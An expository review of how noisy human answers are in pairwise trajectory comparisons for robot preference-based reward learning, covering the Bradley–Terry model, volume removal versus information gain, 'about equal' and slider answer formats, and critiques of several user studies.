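# How noisy people are when they compare robot trajectories: evidence from user studies

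## How robots learn from comparisons, and what counts as a noisy answer

Preference-based reward learning is a method for teaching a robot what a person wants. The robot shows the person two recorded movements and asks which is better. A program called the learner uses many such answers to work out a reward function, which is a rule that scores robot behaviour. The robot can then use that rule to plan movements that nobody has judged yet. A trajectory is one recorded movement from start to finish, and a query asks a person to compare two or more trajectories.

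Roboticists like comparisons because people find the alternatives difficult. Writing a reward function by hand is hard for a task as loosely specified as housework. A robot can also learn from demonstrations, but *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) notes that steering an arm with many joints is awkward and that people do not always demonstrate the behavior they want from the robot. Drivers, for instance, seem to want an autonomous car to be more timid than they are. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) points out that people also cannot reliably put a number on a single robot action. Saying which of two movements is better is easier, but each answer carries at most one bit of information, and some answers are wrong, in a sense that needs careful definition.

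### A robot that serves drinks

One of Bıyık's examples is a robot that brings someone a drink. The person may care which drink the robot brings (milk, orange juice or water) and how it brings it. If the robot reaches over the stove, the drink could get warm and the arm might knock a pan's handle. A route around the stove avoids both problems.

The robot describes each trajectory by a few measured quantities, called features, which here might be the time taken, the distance from the stove and the distance from the pan handle. In the simplest and most common version, the reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the total is the trajectory's return. The features are fixed in advance, but the robot has to learn the weights because they differ between people. An impatient person might penalize time heavily, while a cautious one might penalize passing close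 to the handle.

The robot starts with a probability distribution over the weights the person might have. It shows two trajectories, and the person picks one. The robot then raises the probability of the sets of weights that made this pick likely, lowers the probability of the rest, and chooses the next pair to show. When the questions stop, it can use the mean of the final distribution as its estimate of the weights and plan with that.

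### The standard preference model

The updating step needs a preference model, a formula that gives the probability of each answer from the two trajectories and a reward function. Most of the field uses the same one:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) and R(B) are the returns of the two trajectories. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably a person picks the trajectory with the higher return. The formula has several names, including Bradley–Terry, Boltzmann-rational and softmax, which are equivalent when there are only two options.

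With β at 1, a person picks the better trajectory about 52% of the time when the return gap is 0.1, about 73% when it is 1, and about 95% when it is 3. When the gap is zero, the person picks each trajectory half the time. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% requires roughly doubling the gap, from about 2.2 to about 4.6. As *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains, setting β to 0 describes a person who chooses at random, and letting it grow without limit describes one who always picks the best option.

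*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a more intuitive way to read the formula, in which a person multiplies each option's value by β, adds a random error to each result, and picks the option with the larger total. Even an attentive person then gives inconsistent answers about a near-tied pair, meaning two trajectories whose returns differ very little, because small errors are enough to reverse the order.

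The formula depends only on the gap in return, not on how the movements look. A fast route over the stove and a slow one around it look quite different but may be worth exactly the same to someone, while two almost identical routes may differ in value because in one the gripper clips the pan. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposes models of non-expert teachers who make more errors when the trajectories are similar. The formula also implies that mistakes vanish as the gap grows, although people still get bored or press the wrong key. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an older remedy, which assumes that people follow the formula 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise, so they still get about one question in twenty wrong however obvious the answer is.

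β can be interpreted only relative to a reward scale, because the formula depends on the product of β and the return gap. Multiplying all rewards by ten and dividing β by ten changes no prediction. For example, a gap of 1 at β = 1 and a gap of 10 at β = 0.1 both give a 73% chance of choosing the trajectory with the higher return. A β of 2 from a driving study and a β of 0.5 from a kitchen study therefore don't show that participants in the driving study were more careful, unless both studies measured reward in the same units. Learning methods have to fix the scale by convention. Bıyık and Sadigh, for example, limit the length of the weight vector to 1, because multiplying the weights by any positive number leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. Others leave β out, which fixes it at 1, so the size of the learned rewards also reflects how reliable the person is. Kaufmann and colleagues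 note that estimating β itself requires a calibration reward to measure it against.

### Why the questions become close

Suppose the drinks robot considers only two possible customers, one hurried and one cautious, each with a starting probability of 50%. The route over the stove has a return 1 higher than the route around it for the hurried customer, and 1 lower for the cautious one. If β is 1, a cautious customer has a 73% chance of picking the route around the stove, and a hurried one has a 27% chance. So if the person picks that route, the robot's probability for "cautious" rises to 73%. A second pair with the same gaps in return and the same kind of answer raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%.

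By then the robot can predict the answer to another question of this kind, so it would learn almost nothing by asking. It learns more from questions whose answers it cannot predict. One widely used rule, maximum volume removal, chooses the query expected to eliminate the most probability from the distribution over possible weights. Bıyık explains that in practice this means looking for queries whose answers are all equally likely given what the robot has learned so far.

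This rule does not distinguish between two reasons that answers can be equally likely. The robot may not know the person's taste, or the two trajectories may be about equally good to anybody. Bıyık proves that the rule's best solutions include a trajectory paired with itself, which is the worst possible query because the robot learns nothing from the answer. With two options, the expected removal can never exceed one half, and the identical pair reaches exactly one half because each answer has a 50% chance whatever the weights are.

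A later rule, information gain, still rewards uncertainty in the robot's prediction but subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights. The best query is one whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person finds easy to give. This removes the absurd cases, but the rule still somewhat favours ties. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the geometric reason. The robot is most uncertain about trajectories that score the same under its current estimate of the weights. Early on the estimate is poor, so a tie for the robot may be an easy choice for the person. As the estimate approaches the person's true weights, trajectories that tie for the robot nearly tie for the person too. The drinks robot might end up asking the person to compare a slow, wide detour with a quick, tight one in which the time saved almost exactly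 offsets the extra risk.

Robots that skip the explicit estimate and search directly for better movements can also end up asking people to compare similar options. Dennler and colleagues describe a search method that draws new candidates from around the current favourite. Those candidates tend to look alike, and people rank them less consistently. The questions can therefore get harder as the robot learns, and averages over random pairs may poorly predict the answers it will get late in a session.

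### Four measurements that share the name "noise"

When researchers report that people's answers were noisy, they may be reporting any of four quantities, each of which takes different data to measure.

An answer can be counted as noisy if it contradicts a known reward function. Researchers fix the function beforehand, compute which trajectory in each pair has the higher return, and count the answers that disagree. The share that agrees is the label accuracy. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports this measurement for two sets of human judgments about a simulated robot hand turning a pen. The answers contradicted the task's reward 60% of the time in one set and 55% in the other. The paper treats these labels as exceptionally noisy, though guessing would give 50%. If each figure rests on 100 pairs, as the description of the data suggests, chance alone moves it by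 about five points, so the 55% is hard to distinguish from guessing and the 60% is borderline. If the true rate is above 50%, carelessness does not explain it. People could produce such a rate with perfectly consistent answers if they judged by something other than the programmed reward, such as how smoothly the hand moves.

Researchers can't make this count for a private preference, because nobody else can look up how much a person minds a detour around the stove. Dennler and colleagues define their problem this way: the robot can't observe the user's reward function directly and can only infer it from the interaction. Scoring the answers against a reward function learned from those same answers doesn't solve this, because the learner has already fitted the function to them. Researchers who want to measure label accuracy must therefore give people a rule to judge by, which means they measure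 how well people apply someone else's rule.

Measuring **disagreement between people** requires several raters to compare the same pairs of trajectories, but it doesn't require a reward function. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one annotator prefers the first of two robot trajectories, another prefers the second, a third calls them equal and a fourth gives no label. None of the four is necessarily mistaken. A customer who hates waiting and one who fears spills will disagree about the stove every time, and a learner that pools their answers will treat this difference in taste as random error.

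**Contradiction of one's own earlier answer** does not have that ambiguity, and measuring it takes only one rater and some repeated pairs. *PrefMoE* distinguishes it from disagreement between people. In a study of how people compare pick-and-place movements, *FARPLS* (2024) had each participant label 115 pairs and used 10 pairs to check consistency, so one changed answer moves a person's consistency score by ten percentage points.

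Under the standard model, a person who picks the better trajectory with probability p, independently each time, reverses their answer with probability 2p(1 − p). At β = 1, that is about 9% for a return gap of 3, 39% for a gap of 1, and almost 50% for a gap of 0.1. People will therefore look reliable if the repeated pairs have large gaps. They will also look reliable if the repeats come soon enough for them to remember their first answers. A low reversal rate also doesn't prove accuracy, because someone who misunderstands the task can misunderstand it the same way twice.

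*A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021) measured these two kinds of consistency. Four people scored robot behaviour on two questions, and each scored 200 samples twice. On the first question, their agreement with their own earlier scores was "almost perfect" on a standard scale, while agreement between people was mostly one level lower, at "substantial". Both were generally lower on the second question, where the researchers expected opinions to differ. People scored single scenes, so these levels do not carry over to pairwise choices.

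**Poor fit to the assumed preference model** means that a formula fitted to people's answers predicts those answers badly. The result depends on which model is fitted. Bıyık names several causes besides uncertainty. People may weigh features that the robot does not measure, their preferences may not follow the assumed form of reward function, or they may change their minds for a reason. In one of Bıyık's driving examples, a user first favours giving way to a car that cuts in, becomes frustrated, and in a later query favours blocking it. A learner that assumes one fixed reward function treats this inconsistency as noise. The model may also be wrong to assume that people compare trajectories by their returns. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an alternative in which people judge a trajectory by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. A model built on returns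 can predict answers badly even when they follow regret closely.

### Ways to answer

The format of the answer affects all four measurements. A strict query requires the person to pick one trajectory. This keeps the interface simple, but Bıyık warns that people who are indifferent may give noisier responses, and the data then contain random choices that look the same as considered preferences.

A weak preference query adds the answer "about equal", which the learner can use as evidence that the two returns are close. Yuan and colleagues code a preference as 0 or 1 and a tie as 0.5, and the penalty for a tie is smallest when the learned reward function gives both trajectories the same return. Other methods include ties in the preference model by using an indifference threshold, δ, which sets how large a difference must be before a person tends to notice it.

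A person who skips a comparison declines to judge it, which may mean that they cannot tell the trajectories apart or that both are too poor to be worth comparing. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), which adds simulated human errors to its training data, gives skipped comparisons zero weight in training but keeps "equal" answers as uncertain labels.

On a graded scale, people indicate how much better one option is, which in Bıyık's version they do by moving a slider between the two trajectories. In the model, the slider's position is proportional to the difference in return until the slider reaches its end, with some random error in the placement. A slider with only three positions is a weak preference query. Bıyık proves that if people placed the slider without error, the worst-case error of the learned weights would never be larger than with forced choices on the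 same pairs, because a forced choice reveals only the sign of the difference, while the slider also reveals its size. The proof does not cover the placement errors that real people make.

A made-up case shows how much the format alone can change a result. Suppose a person answers 100 queries at β = 1, of which 60 have a return gap of 3 and 40 have a gap of 0.1. Under forced choice, the expected label accuracy is about 78%. If the same person may skip, and skips all 40 close pairs, accuracy on the remaining answers rises to 95%, even though the person is no better at judging robot movements. The query clarity ratio, the share of queries for which a person gives a preference instead of skipping, falls from 100% to 60%.

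## Questions people could not answer in the Fetch, Driver and Tosser study

People answer less reliably when comparing two closely matched trajectories, so the noise in their answers depends partly on how the robot picks its questions. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) compared two rules for picking questions, volume removal and information gain, in *Asking Easy Questions*. After each question, they asked people how easy it had been to choose.

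The paper opens with the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast to move when it picks up plates from a kitchen table. The robot starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the person's favourite. It can halve this range by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but hardly anyone could see the difference. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a choice between 2 and 8 metres per second would divide the range at the same point, and only people whose ideal is near 5 would hesitate. A robot that chooses its questions by volume removal would not favour the easier one.

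### How volume removal goes wrong

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used volume removal to learn how people want an autonomous car to drive. Their robot reached the desired reward function faster than robots that did not choose their questions. The "volume" is the total probability the robot assigns to all the weights a person might have. After an answer, the robot multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that someone with those weights would give that answer, which lowers the total below 1. Volume removal scores a question by the expected size of this drop, before the robot rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 again.

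The drinks robot from the previous section shows why this is the wrong moment to measure. It again starts with "hurried" and "cautious" at 50% each, but this time hurried customers always pick the route over the stove and cautious ones always pick the detour. If the person picks the stove route, "hurried" stays at 50% and "cautious" falls to zero, so the total drops from 100% to 50%. Rescaling then raises "hurried" to 100%, which leaves no uncertainty about the customer.

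If the robot instead shows the same movement twice, both kinds of customer pick the left-hand clip half the time. Both probabilities fall to 25%, so the total again drops by half. Rescaling brings each back to 50%, so the robot has learned nothing. Volume removal still gives this question the same score as the previous one, 0.5.

The proof by Bıyık and colleagues that no question can score higher rests on a short calculation. With two options, let p be the robot's overall probability that the person will pick the first. That answer would remove 1 − p of the total, and the other answer would remove p. The expected removal is therefore

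p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which peaks at one half when p is 0.5. With K options the ceiling is 1 − 1/K, which a query made of K copies of one trajectory always reaches.

The printed proof has an error that doesn't affect this conclusion. It squares the probabilities before averaging them over the possible weights, while the rule averages first. The identical pair scores 0.5 in either order, but the printed order would give the fully revealing question about the stove a score of 0, which contradicts the paper's example of an easy question that ties with a hard one.

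Volume removal had still worked well in earlier studies, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to imperfect optimization. A search through all possible movements tends to stop at a local optimum, a pair that scores higher than similar pairs but not the highest of all, and such pairs can be informative. A more thorough search could therefore produce worse questions.

Bıyık and Sadigh had ten people answer 150 questions generated by a version of volume removal for a driving task and a throwing task. In the throwing task, the robot's estimates of what some people wanted stayed uncertain. The researchers attribute this to these people not knowing how to compare the options when one throw dropped the ball between two baskets.

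### Subtracting the person's own uncertainty

Information gain measures how much the robot expects to learn after the rescaling, by the subtraction described in the previous section:

information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty about the answer

The robot's uncertainty comes from its overall prediction, which mixes all the weights it still considers possible. For the person's uncertainty, the robot takes each possible set of weights in turn, calculates how unpredictable the answer would be if those weights were the true ones, and averages the results. It measures both in bits. For a question with two possible answers, whose probabilities are p and 1 − p, the uncertainty is

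H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A coin flip has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and an answer that is certain in advance has an uncertainty of 0.

The drinks robot could ask any of three questions that split its two hypotheses evenly. In each, hurried customers lean towards one route and cautious customers lean equally strongly towards the other. The robot's overall prediction is 50–50 each time, so its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. The questions differ only in how reliably customers pick the route that suits them.

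| How often the person picks the route that suits them | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin flip) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| 80% | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.5 |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 |

The middle row can be checked by starting from the answer's reliability. An answer that is 80% reliable moves the robot from 50% to 80% confidence about the type of customer. This reduces its uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, a gain of 0.28 bits.

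In the standard preference model with β at 1, 80% reliability requires a return gap of about 1.4. The information gained from a question falls quickly as the gap narrows. In the same two-customer setting, a question yields about 0.72 bits with a gap of 3, 0.16 with a gap of 1, and 0.002 with a gap of 0.1. The question with a gap of 0.1 may take just as long to answer as the one with a gap of 1, but it yields about one-ninetieth as much information. A question about an identical pair yields zero bits, the lowest possible score.

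The 2019 paper also guaranteed that choosing the best question at each step comes close to the best possible sequence of questions. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues withdrew this guarantee in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (2021). They explain that when each new question depends on earlier answers, such a guarantee requires a mathematical property called adaptive submodularity, which information gain lacks.

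A more practical weakness is that the robot never observes the person's uncertainty but calculates it from the preference model. Bıyık lists β as 1 for these experiments, a value set in advance rather than fitted to the participants. This choice affects which questions the robot treats as easy. In the two-customer example, a gap of 0.5 yields about 0.04 bits at β = 1, but would yield about 0.61 bits for someone whose true β is 5. A robot that assumes β = 1 would therefore avoid close questions that this careful person could answer well. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person, and suggest learning a separate model for each user.

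### Three tasks and thirty questions

The researchers tested both rules on people in three tasks. In Driver, a simulated car shares a road with another vehicle, and the reward function depends on the car's lane position, speed, heading and distance from the other vehicle. In Tosser, a simulated robot hits a falling capsule towards baskets, and the reward function depends on how far forward the capsule travels, how high it rises, how often it flips and how close it lands to a basket.

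The third task used a physical Fetch robot, a mobile base with an arm, which had to reach for a goal among obstacles. The task's features were the gripper's distance from the goal, its height above the table and its distance from an obstacle. For the user study, the researchers dropped a fourth feature, speed, and had the arm move straight to its final position.

Fifteen people took part in the simulated tasks and 12 in the Fetch task. Each participant first ranked the features, which the researchers had described in plain language, and then answered 30 strict queries, 15 from each rule. The queries came in random order, and participants did not know which rule had produced each one.

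After each question, participants rated the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" from 1 to 7. They also answered yes or no to "Can you tell the difference between the options presented?" At the end of Driver and Tosser, they watched two more trajectories. The robot had planned one using the reward function it learned through information gain and the other using the reward function it learned through volume removal. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the information-gain trajectory matched their preferences better.

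A participant could truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether two movements look different and still have no idea which is better. This difficulty can also lower the ease rating, but so may a confusing clip.

Participants had to choose even when they could not see a difference. If the two trajectories had identical features, a random choice only wasted a question, because every set of weights predicts it equally well. If the features differed in ways people could not see, the robot treated a random choice as evidence about what the person wanted.

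### Ease, indistinguishable pairs and final preference

| Measure and test | Driver | Tosser | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of choosing (two-sample t-test) | Information gain easier, p < 0.005 | Information gain easier, p < 0.005 | Information gain easier, p < 0.005 |
| Number of pairs that participants could not tell apart (paired t-test) | Fewer with information gain, p < 0.05 | Fewer with information gain, p < 0.005 | No significant difference reported |
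| Final preference (one-sample t-test) | Information gain preferred, p < 0.05 | Information gain preferred, p < 0.05 | Not tested |

Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, volume removal produced several pairs that participants could not tell apart, while information gain largely avoided them. For Fetch, the paper reports neither a significant difference in how often this happened nor a p-value. With only 12 people, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the two rules may still differ on the physical robot.

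The ease result is less certain than its p-values suggest. A two-sample t-test treats the ratings of the two rules as coming from separate groups, but every participant rated both. If the researchers averaged each person's ratings before running the test, ignoring the pairing probably made it more conservative. If they entered every rating separately, they counted 15 ratings from one person as 15 independent observations, and the p-values are too small. The paper does not specify which they did.

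The charts also don't show clearly how much people differed, because their error bars have been labelled in two ways. The 2019 paper labels them as standard deviations, Bıyık and colleagues relabelled them as standard errors in 2021, and Bıyık's 2022 thesis labels them as standard deviations again. With 15 people, a standard deviation is almost four times as large as a standard error.

A participant's comment in a separate experiment in the 2021 article supports the idea that volume removal asks confusing questions. Fifteen people trained a Fetch robot with one demonstration and 15 volume-removal questions. One found it "tricky to understand" what the questions were getting at and wanted the robot to point out, for example, which trajectory avoided collisions better. Easy questions can also be puzzling. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) argues that people may find questions arbitrary and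 misleading when a robot chooses them only for the information the answers provide.

The choice of baseline matters more than these measurement details. The user study compared information gain only with volume removal, not with randomly chosen pairs. In the paper's simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection but far fewer than volume removal. The participants' ratings may therefore mainly reflect how hard the volume-removal questions were.

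The way the robot searched for questions may have made them harder. The researchers generated 500,000 pairs of random movements in advance, and the computer searched the whole pool for the best pair each time it asked a question. In earlier work, by their account, the search was imperfect, and this had helped volume removal. They repeated the simulated comparison with a continuous search in Driver, Tosser and an abstract test system, and the robot still learned faster with information gain, but they did not repeat the ease ratings with people.

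Later researchers have nevertheless treated the result as general. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) calls information gain standard for preference learning and cites this study to support the claim that it makes learning faster and questions easier. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also uses information gain to choose questions, but for neural network reward functions.

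The final preference result suggests that easier questions came with better learning, but each participant made only one such comparison per task. The statement they rated always favoured information gain, so anyone who tends to agree with statements would have pushed the result that way. Fetch has no result because planning the two final trajectories would have taken too much computation. Even a clear preference would not show that participants made fewer mistakes under information gain, because a robot that asks more informative questions learns more even from a person who never makes mistakes.

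### Why the study has no human error rate

To make participants more consistent, the researchers asked them to rank the features first. People who have just ranked safety above speed may keep to that order for the next 30 questions, so their answers may be less noisy than those of people who haven't ranked the features.

The researchers still could not count wrong answers, because nobody knew the participants' true reward weights and the ranking does not provide them. Suppose a participant ranks distance from the other car above speed. That person could reasonably pick either a much faster trajectory or one that keeps slightly more distance, because the ranking does not specify how much speed is worth a given amount of distance.

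The wrong answers in the paper come from simulated users with randomly assigned weights. Some of these users could answer "about equal". Those who had to choose gave on average between 2.8 and 3.5 wrong answers under information gain, depending on the task, and between 5.1 and 6.0 under volume removal. The simulated users made errors according to the same formula that the robot used to predict which questions would be easy, so the drop in errors is partly built into the test. Real people who get bored, misread a clip or care about an unmeasured feature would make mistakes that the robot could not foresee.

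More recent studies give participants a reward function to follow. *CRED* (2026) defined one in its task instructions and asked each participant six queries per task. Participants found the questions from its new method easier to evaluate than those from two other methods. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) told participants that a robot carrying coffee should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and a person. It also showed them three trajectories chosen under the true reward function before asking ten questions in each of two tasks. Both studies scored the reward function that the robot had learned by the end. That score depends on the questions and the learning method as well as on the person, so it can be good even when many answers are wrong.

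## Letting people answer "about equal"

Participants in the Driver and Tosser study had to guess when they saw no difference. A weak preference query would have let them answer "about equal" instead. To learn from that answer, the robot needs a preference model that predicts when people will give it.

### A preference model with a threshold

For their 2019 simulations, Bıyık and colleagues adapted a choice model that Krishnan published in the journal *Management Science* in 1977. It adds one parameter, the indifference threshold δ, to the standard formula:

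P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(A) − R(B)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

One way to read these lines is that a person perceives the gap in return with some random error. They pick A if the perceived gap favours A by more than δ, pick B if it favours B by more than δ, and otherwise answer "about equal". The third line is the remaining probability. When δ is 0, that probability is 0 and the model becomes the standard one.

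The formulas assume β = 1. For any other β, each return is first multiplied by β, so the threshold in units of reward is δ/β. A value of δ, like a value of β, therefore means little without the reward scale.

With δ at 1, the model gives these probabilities:

| Gap in return | Forced choice: better / worse | With the option: better / about equal / worse | Share of picks that are right, with the option |
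|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 27% / 46% / 27% | (no right answer) |
| 1 | 73% / 27% | 50% / 38% / 12% | 81% |
| 2 | 88% / 12% | 73% / 22% / 5% | 94% |
| 3 | 95% / 5% | 88% / 10% / 2% | 98% |

Suppose a person answers 100 questions with a gap of 2. Under forced choice, they get about 88 right and 12 wrong. When they can also answer "about equal", they choose it for 22 pairs and get 73 right and 5 wrong. The option removes 7 wrong answers but also 15 right ones.

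Offering the option can still help. The two customers from the previous section, one hurried and one cautious, lean equally strongly towards opposite routes. They are equally likely to say "about equal", so that answer does not help the robot tell them apart. Yet a question with a gap of 2 yields about 0.52 bits with the option and 0.47 bits without it, because the remaining picks are more reliable, which more than makes up for there being fewer of them.

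An "about equal" answer is itself informative when the robot doesn't know whether someone cares about a feature. Suppose two routes differ only in how close they pass to the pan handle. The gap is 2 for a customer who minds and 0 for one who doesn't. If the robot starts out considering both equally likely, one "about equal" answer raises its probability that the customer doesn't mind from 50% to 68%.

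People still guess when they can answer "about equal". At δ = 1, they pick one of two equally good trajectories 54% of the time. With a δ of about 2.9, they would call such pairs equal 90% of the time, but they would also answer "about equal" for 71% of pairs with a gap of 2.

### Tests with simulated users

Bıyık and colleagues tested the "about equal" option on 100 simulated users with random reward weights, in Driver, Tosser, Fetch and an abstract test system, with δ set to 1. Simulated users who had the option gave consistently fewer wrong answers than those who had to choose, and the robot learned faster.

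The drop in wrong answers is again partly built into the test, because for any given pair the formula makes a wrong pick less likely whenever δ is greater than 0. Faster learning is less certain in advance, and it may come from the robot receiving fewer wrong answers or from the information in the "about equal" answers.

To separate these, the researchers ran the simulation again and discarded every question answered "about equal". The robot then learned more slowly in Driver, Tosser and Fetch, but the change made very little difference in the abstract system. So the ties carried information, at least when users said "about equal" for the reason the model assumes.

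In practice, a user's δ would be unknown. In another test, each simulated user had a different δ between 0 and 2. A user with δ = 0 never says "about equal", while one with δ = 2 says it for 76% of identical pairs. The robot estimated δ together with the reward weights, assuming only that δ was not negative. It learned more slowly than a robot that was given each user's δ, but still faster than one that forced users to choose.

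Ideally, the robot in that test would have chosen its questions only for what they reveal about the reward weights, but this takes much more computation when δ is also unknown. The researchers instead had the robot choose questions to learn about both, so it may have used some questions to find out how readily a user says "about equal". They note that the same method could estimate β.

The option also partly fixed volume removal, the rule that gives its top score to a trajectory paired with itself. Bıyık and colleagues say that with a third answer, the identical pair is no longer a best solution. This is true at δ = 1, where the pair scores 0.64 and the highest possible score with three answers is 0.67, but not at every δ. When δ is ln 2 (about 0.69), people give each of the three answers to an identical pair a third of the time, so the pair gets the maximum score again. The robot learned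 faster with information gain than with volume removal, whether or not users had the option.

### Real people, line lengths and "I don't know"

The human participants in the 2019 study had no "about equal" option. Two years later, Bıyık and colleagues republished the study's ease ratings in a longer article. In both papers, the "about equal" answers they counted came from simulated users.

In the article's other user study, 15 people trained a Fetch robot both with one demonstration and 15 comparisons and with five keyboard demonstrations alone. The robot had to reach a target while avoiding a block and keeping its gripper low. Participants thought the robot did the task better when its training included comparisons, and they preferred that method (p < 0.05 for both). They did not find it significantly easier (p = 0.297), and several disliked waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

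Many participants had trouble steering the arm, which put the demonstrations-only robot at a disadvantage. That robot often did not attempt to reach the target, because it had learned to give too much weight to avoiding the block. The study therefore shows the value of adding comparisons to demonstrations. The article doesn't specify whether the 15 comparisons allowed ties.

An earlier study, *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise* (Holladay, Javdani and colleagues, 2016), did give real people the choice. It argues that people can recognize a difficult comparison and that a robot should learn from this. Its algorithm, CLAUS, assumes that people are most likely to express uncertainty when two options have nearly the same cost. According to Holladay and colleagues' poster, CLAUS considers many combinations of a cost function and a personal threshold. It then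 picks questions that distinguish between cost functions, without trying to estimate the threshold, so it avoids the wasted questions that the 2019 shortcut allows.

They report that CLAUS needed fewer questions than algorithms that forced a choice and was nearly as accurate. The abstract doesn't include figures for either result, the number of participants, or how often they answered "about equal".

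The talk slides by Holladay and colleagues show that participants in the user evaluation saw two lines and judged which was longer, so this task was not about robots either. The researchers knew the right answer, but the task did not measure personal preference. People call two lines equal when they cannot see a difference, but they may call two robot movements equal because they see the difference and do not mind it.

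Holladay and colleagues also expected people to respond differently to a third button depending on whether it was labeled "I am not sure" or "About Equal", and they used "About Equal" for the comparison with forced choice. Someone who clearly sees that two movements are equally good has no reason to press "I am not sure", because that label describes the person's state of mind, whereas "About Equal" describes the options.

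*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) modelled an "I don't know" answer to a follow-up question, although both the 2019 paper and later work on sliders cite it for the "about equal" option. The robot showed people two clips of simulated driving, asked which was better, and then asked which of seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane, was most responsible for their preference. If a person answered "I don't know" to the follow-up, the robot learned only from the comparison.

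In their simulations, letting users say "I don't know" raised the probability that the robot gave to the true reward weights after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. The researchers then built the option into the robot's method of choosing questions, so that it could avoid ones that people would skip. To their surprise, the probability fell to 0.003. They suspect that volume removal, which they used to choose the questions, worked badly with this model of the user. These figures come from a single reward function, averaged over 100 runs.

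Ten students then took part in a user study. Each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with a follow-up, then chose between the resulting driving styles in ten new situations. They chose the style learned with follow-ups 74% of the time. All of them could skip questions they were unsure about, so the 74% measures the benefit of the follow-ups but not of the option to skip. The paper doesn't report how often they skipped.

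In a small pilot for this study, Basu and colleagues measured human noise by fitting β to a few people's answers. The average was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with a follow-up. At a return gap of 1, people with those values would pick the better trajectory 83% and more than 99% of the time, respectively. Having to give a reason may have made people think harder, and the participants felt that it improved their comparisons. But the robot also chose different pairs in the two conditions. When there was a follow-up, the two trajectories differed in only a few features, which may have made them easier to judge. If so, β depends partly on the questions and may change when the robot chooses them differently.

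### From three answers to a slider

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, come closest to testing an "about equal" option with real people and a real robot task. They compared this option with a 21-position slider whose middle position meant no preference.

Participants watched online videos of a Fetch robot serving a drink at a kitchen counter. They first filled in a form about their preferences on five points, such as the choice of drink and the speed, to encourage consistent answers. The first experiment had 18 participants and the second had 14. Each person answered ten questions per method, then rated a trajectory the robot planned from those answers. They also answered ten more slider questions, which the researchers used only to test how well the robot could predict people's answers.

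The prediction score is a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the learned model gave to the person's ten held-back answers. Higher (less negative) is better. Taking the logarithms as natural, the score can be converted to an average probability per answer:

| People | Answer format | How the robot chose questions | Log-likelihood | Average probability per answer | Rating of final trajectory (1–5) |
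|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Slider | Information gain | −29.7 | 5.1% | 4.2 |
| 18 | Slider | At random | −36.2 | 2.7% | 3.6 |
| 18 | "About equal" | At random | −51.2 | 0.6% | 3.9 |
| 14 | Slider | Information gain | −28.8 | 5.6% | 4.5 |
| 14 | "About equal" | Information gain | −46.0 | 1.0% | 4.2 |

The robot predicted held-back answers far better when it learned from the slider, under both ways of choosing questions (p < .001). Participants' ratings of the final trajectories did not differ significantly between the two formats. Wilde and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy, because ten questions were enough to find a movement people liked even if the robot could not yet rank the worse ones.

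The scores look oddly low next to a simple benchmark, though. A program that gave every slider position the same probability would average 4.8% per answer, or a log-likelihood of about −30. The best slider results barely beat that, and the "about equal" results are much worse. To score that low, the robot must have made confident but wrong predictions about where people would put the slider.

This may be because of how the researchers modelled the third answer. They treated "about equal" as the middle position of a three-position slider, so the model predicts that answer whenever the person would have put a regular slider in the central half of the bar. People may say "about equal" only when the two movements are much closer than that. If someone with a mild preference picks a side, the robot overestimates the strength of that preference and later predicts extreme slider positions. It could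 then score very badly even if it correctly predicts which movement the person prefers.

The simulations fit this explanation. When simulated users made only small errors, the slider had a clearly better prediction score. When their answers were nearly as noisy as the researchers assumed real people's would be, the two formats scored almost the same. The large difference found with real people is therefore hard to explain if they follow the model at that noise level.

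Wilde and colleagues checked whether testing on slider answers gave the slider an unfair advantage. They rescored the first experiment on a mixed set of answers from each person, three from the slider and three from the format that allowed "about equal", and the slider still did better (p < 0.05). But half of that set was still slider answers, so the check doesn't rule out an unfair advantage.

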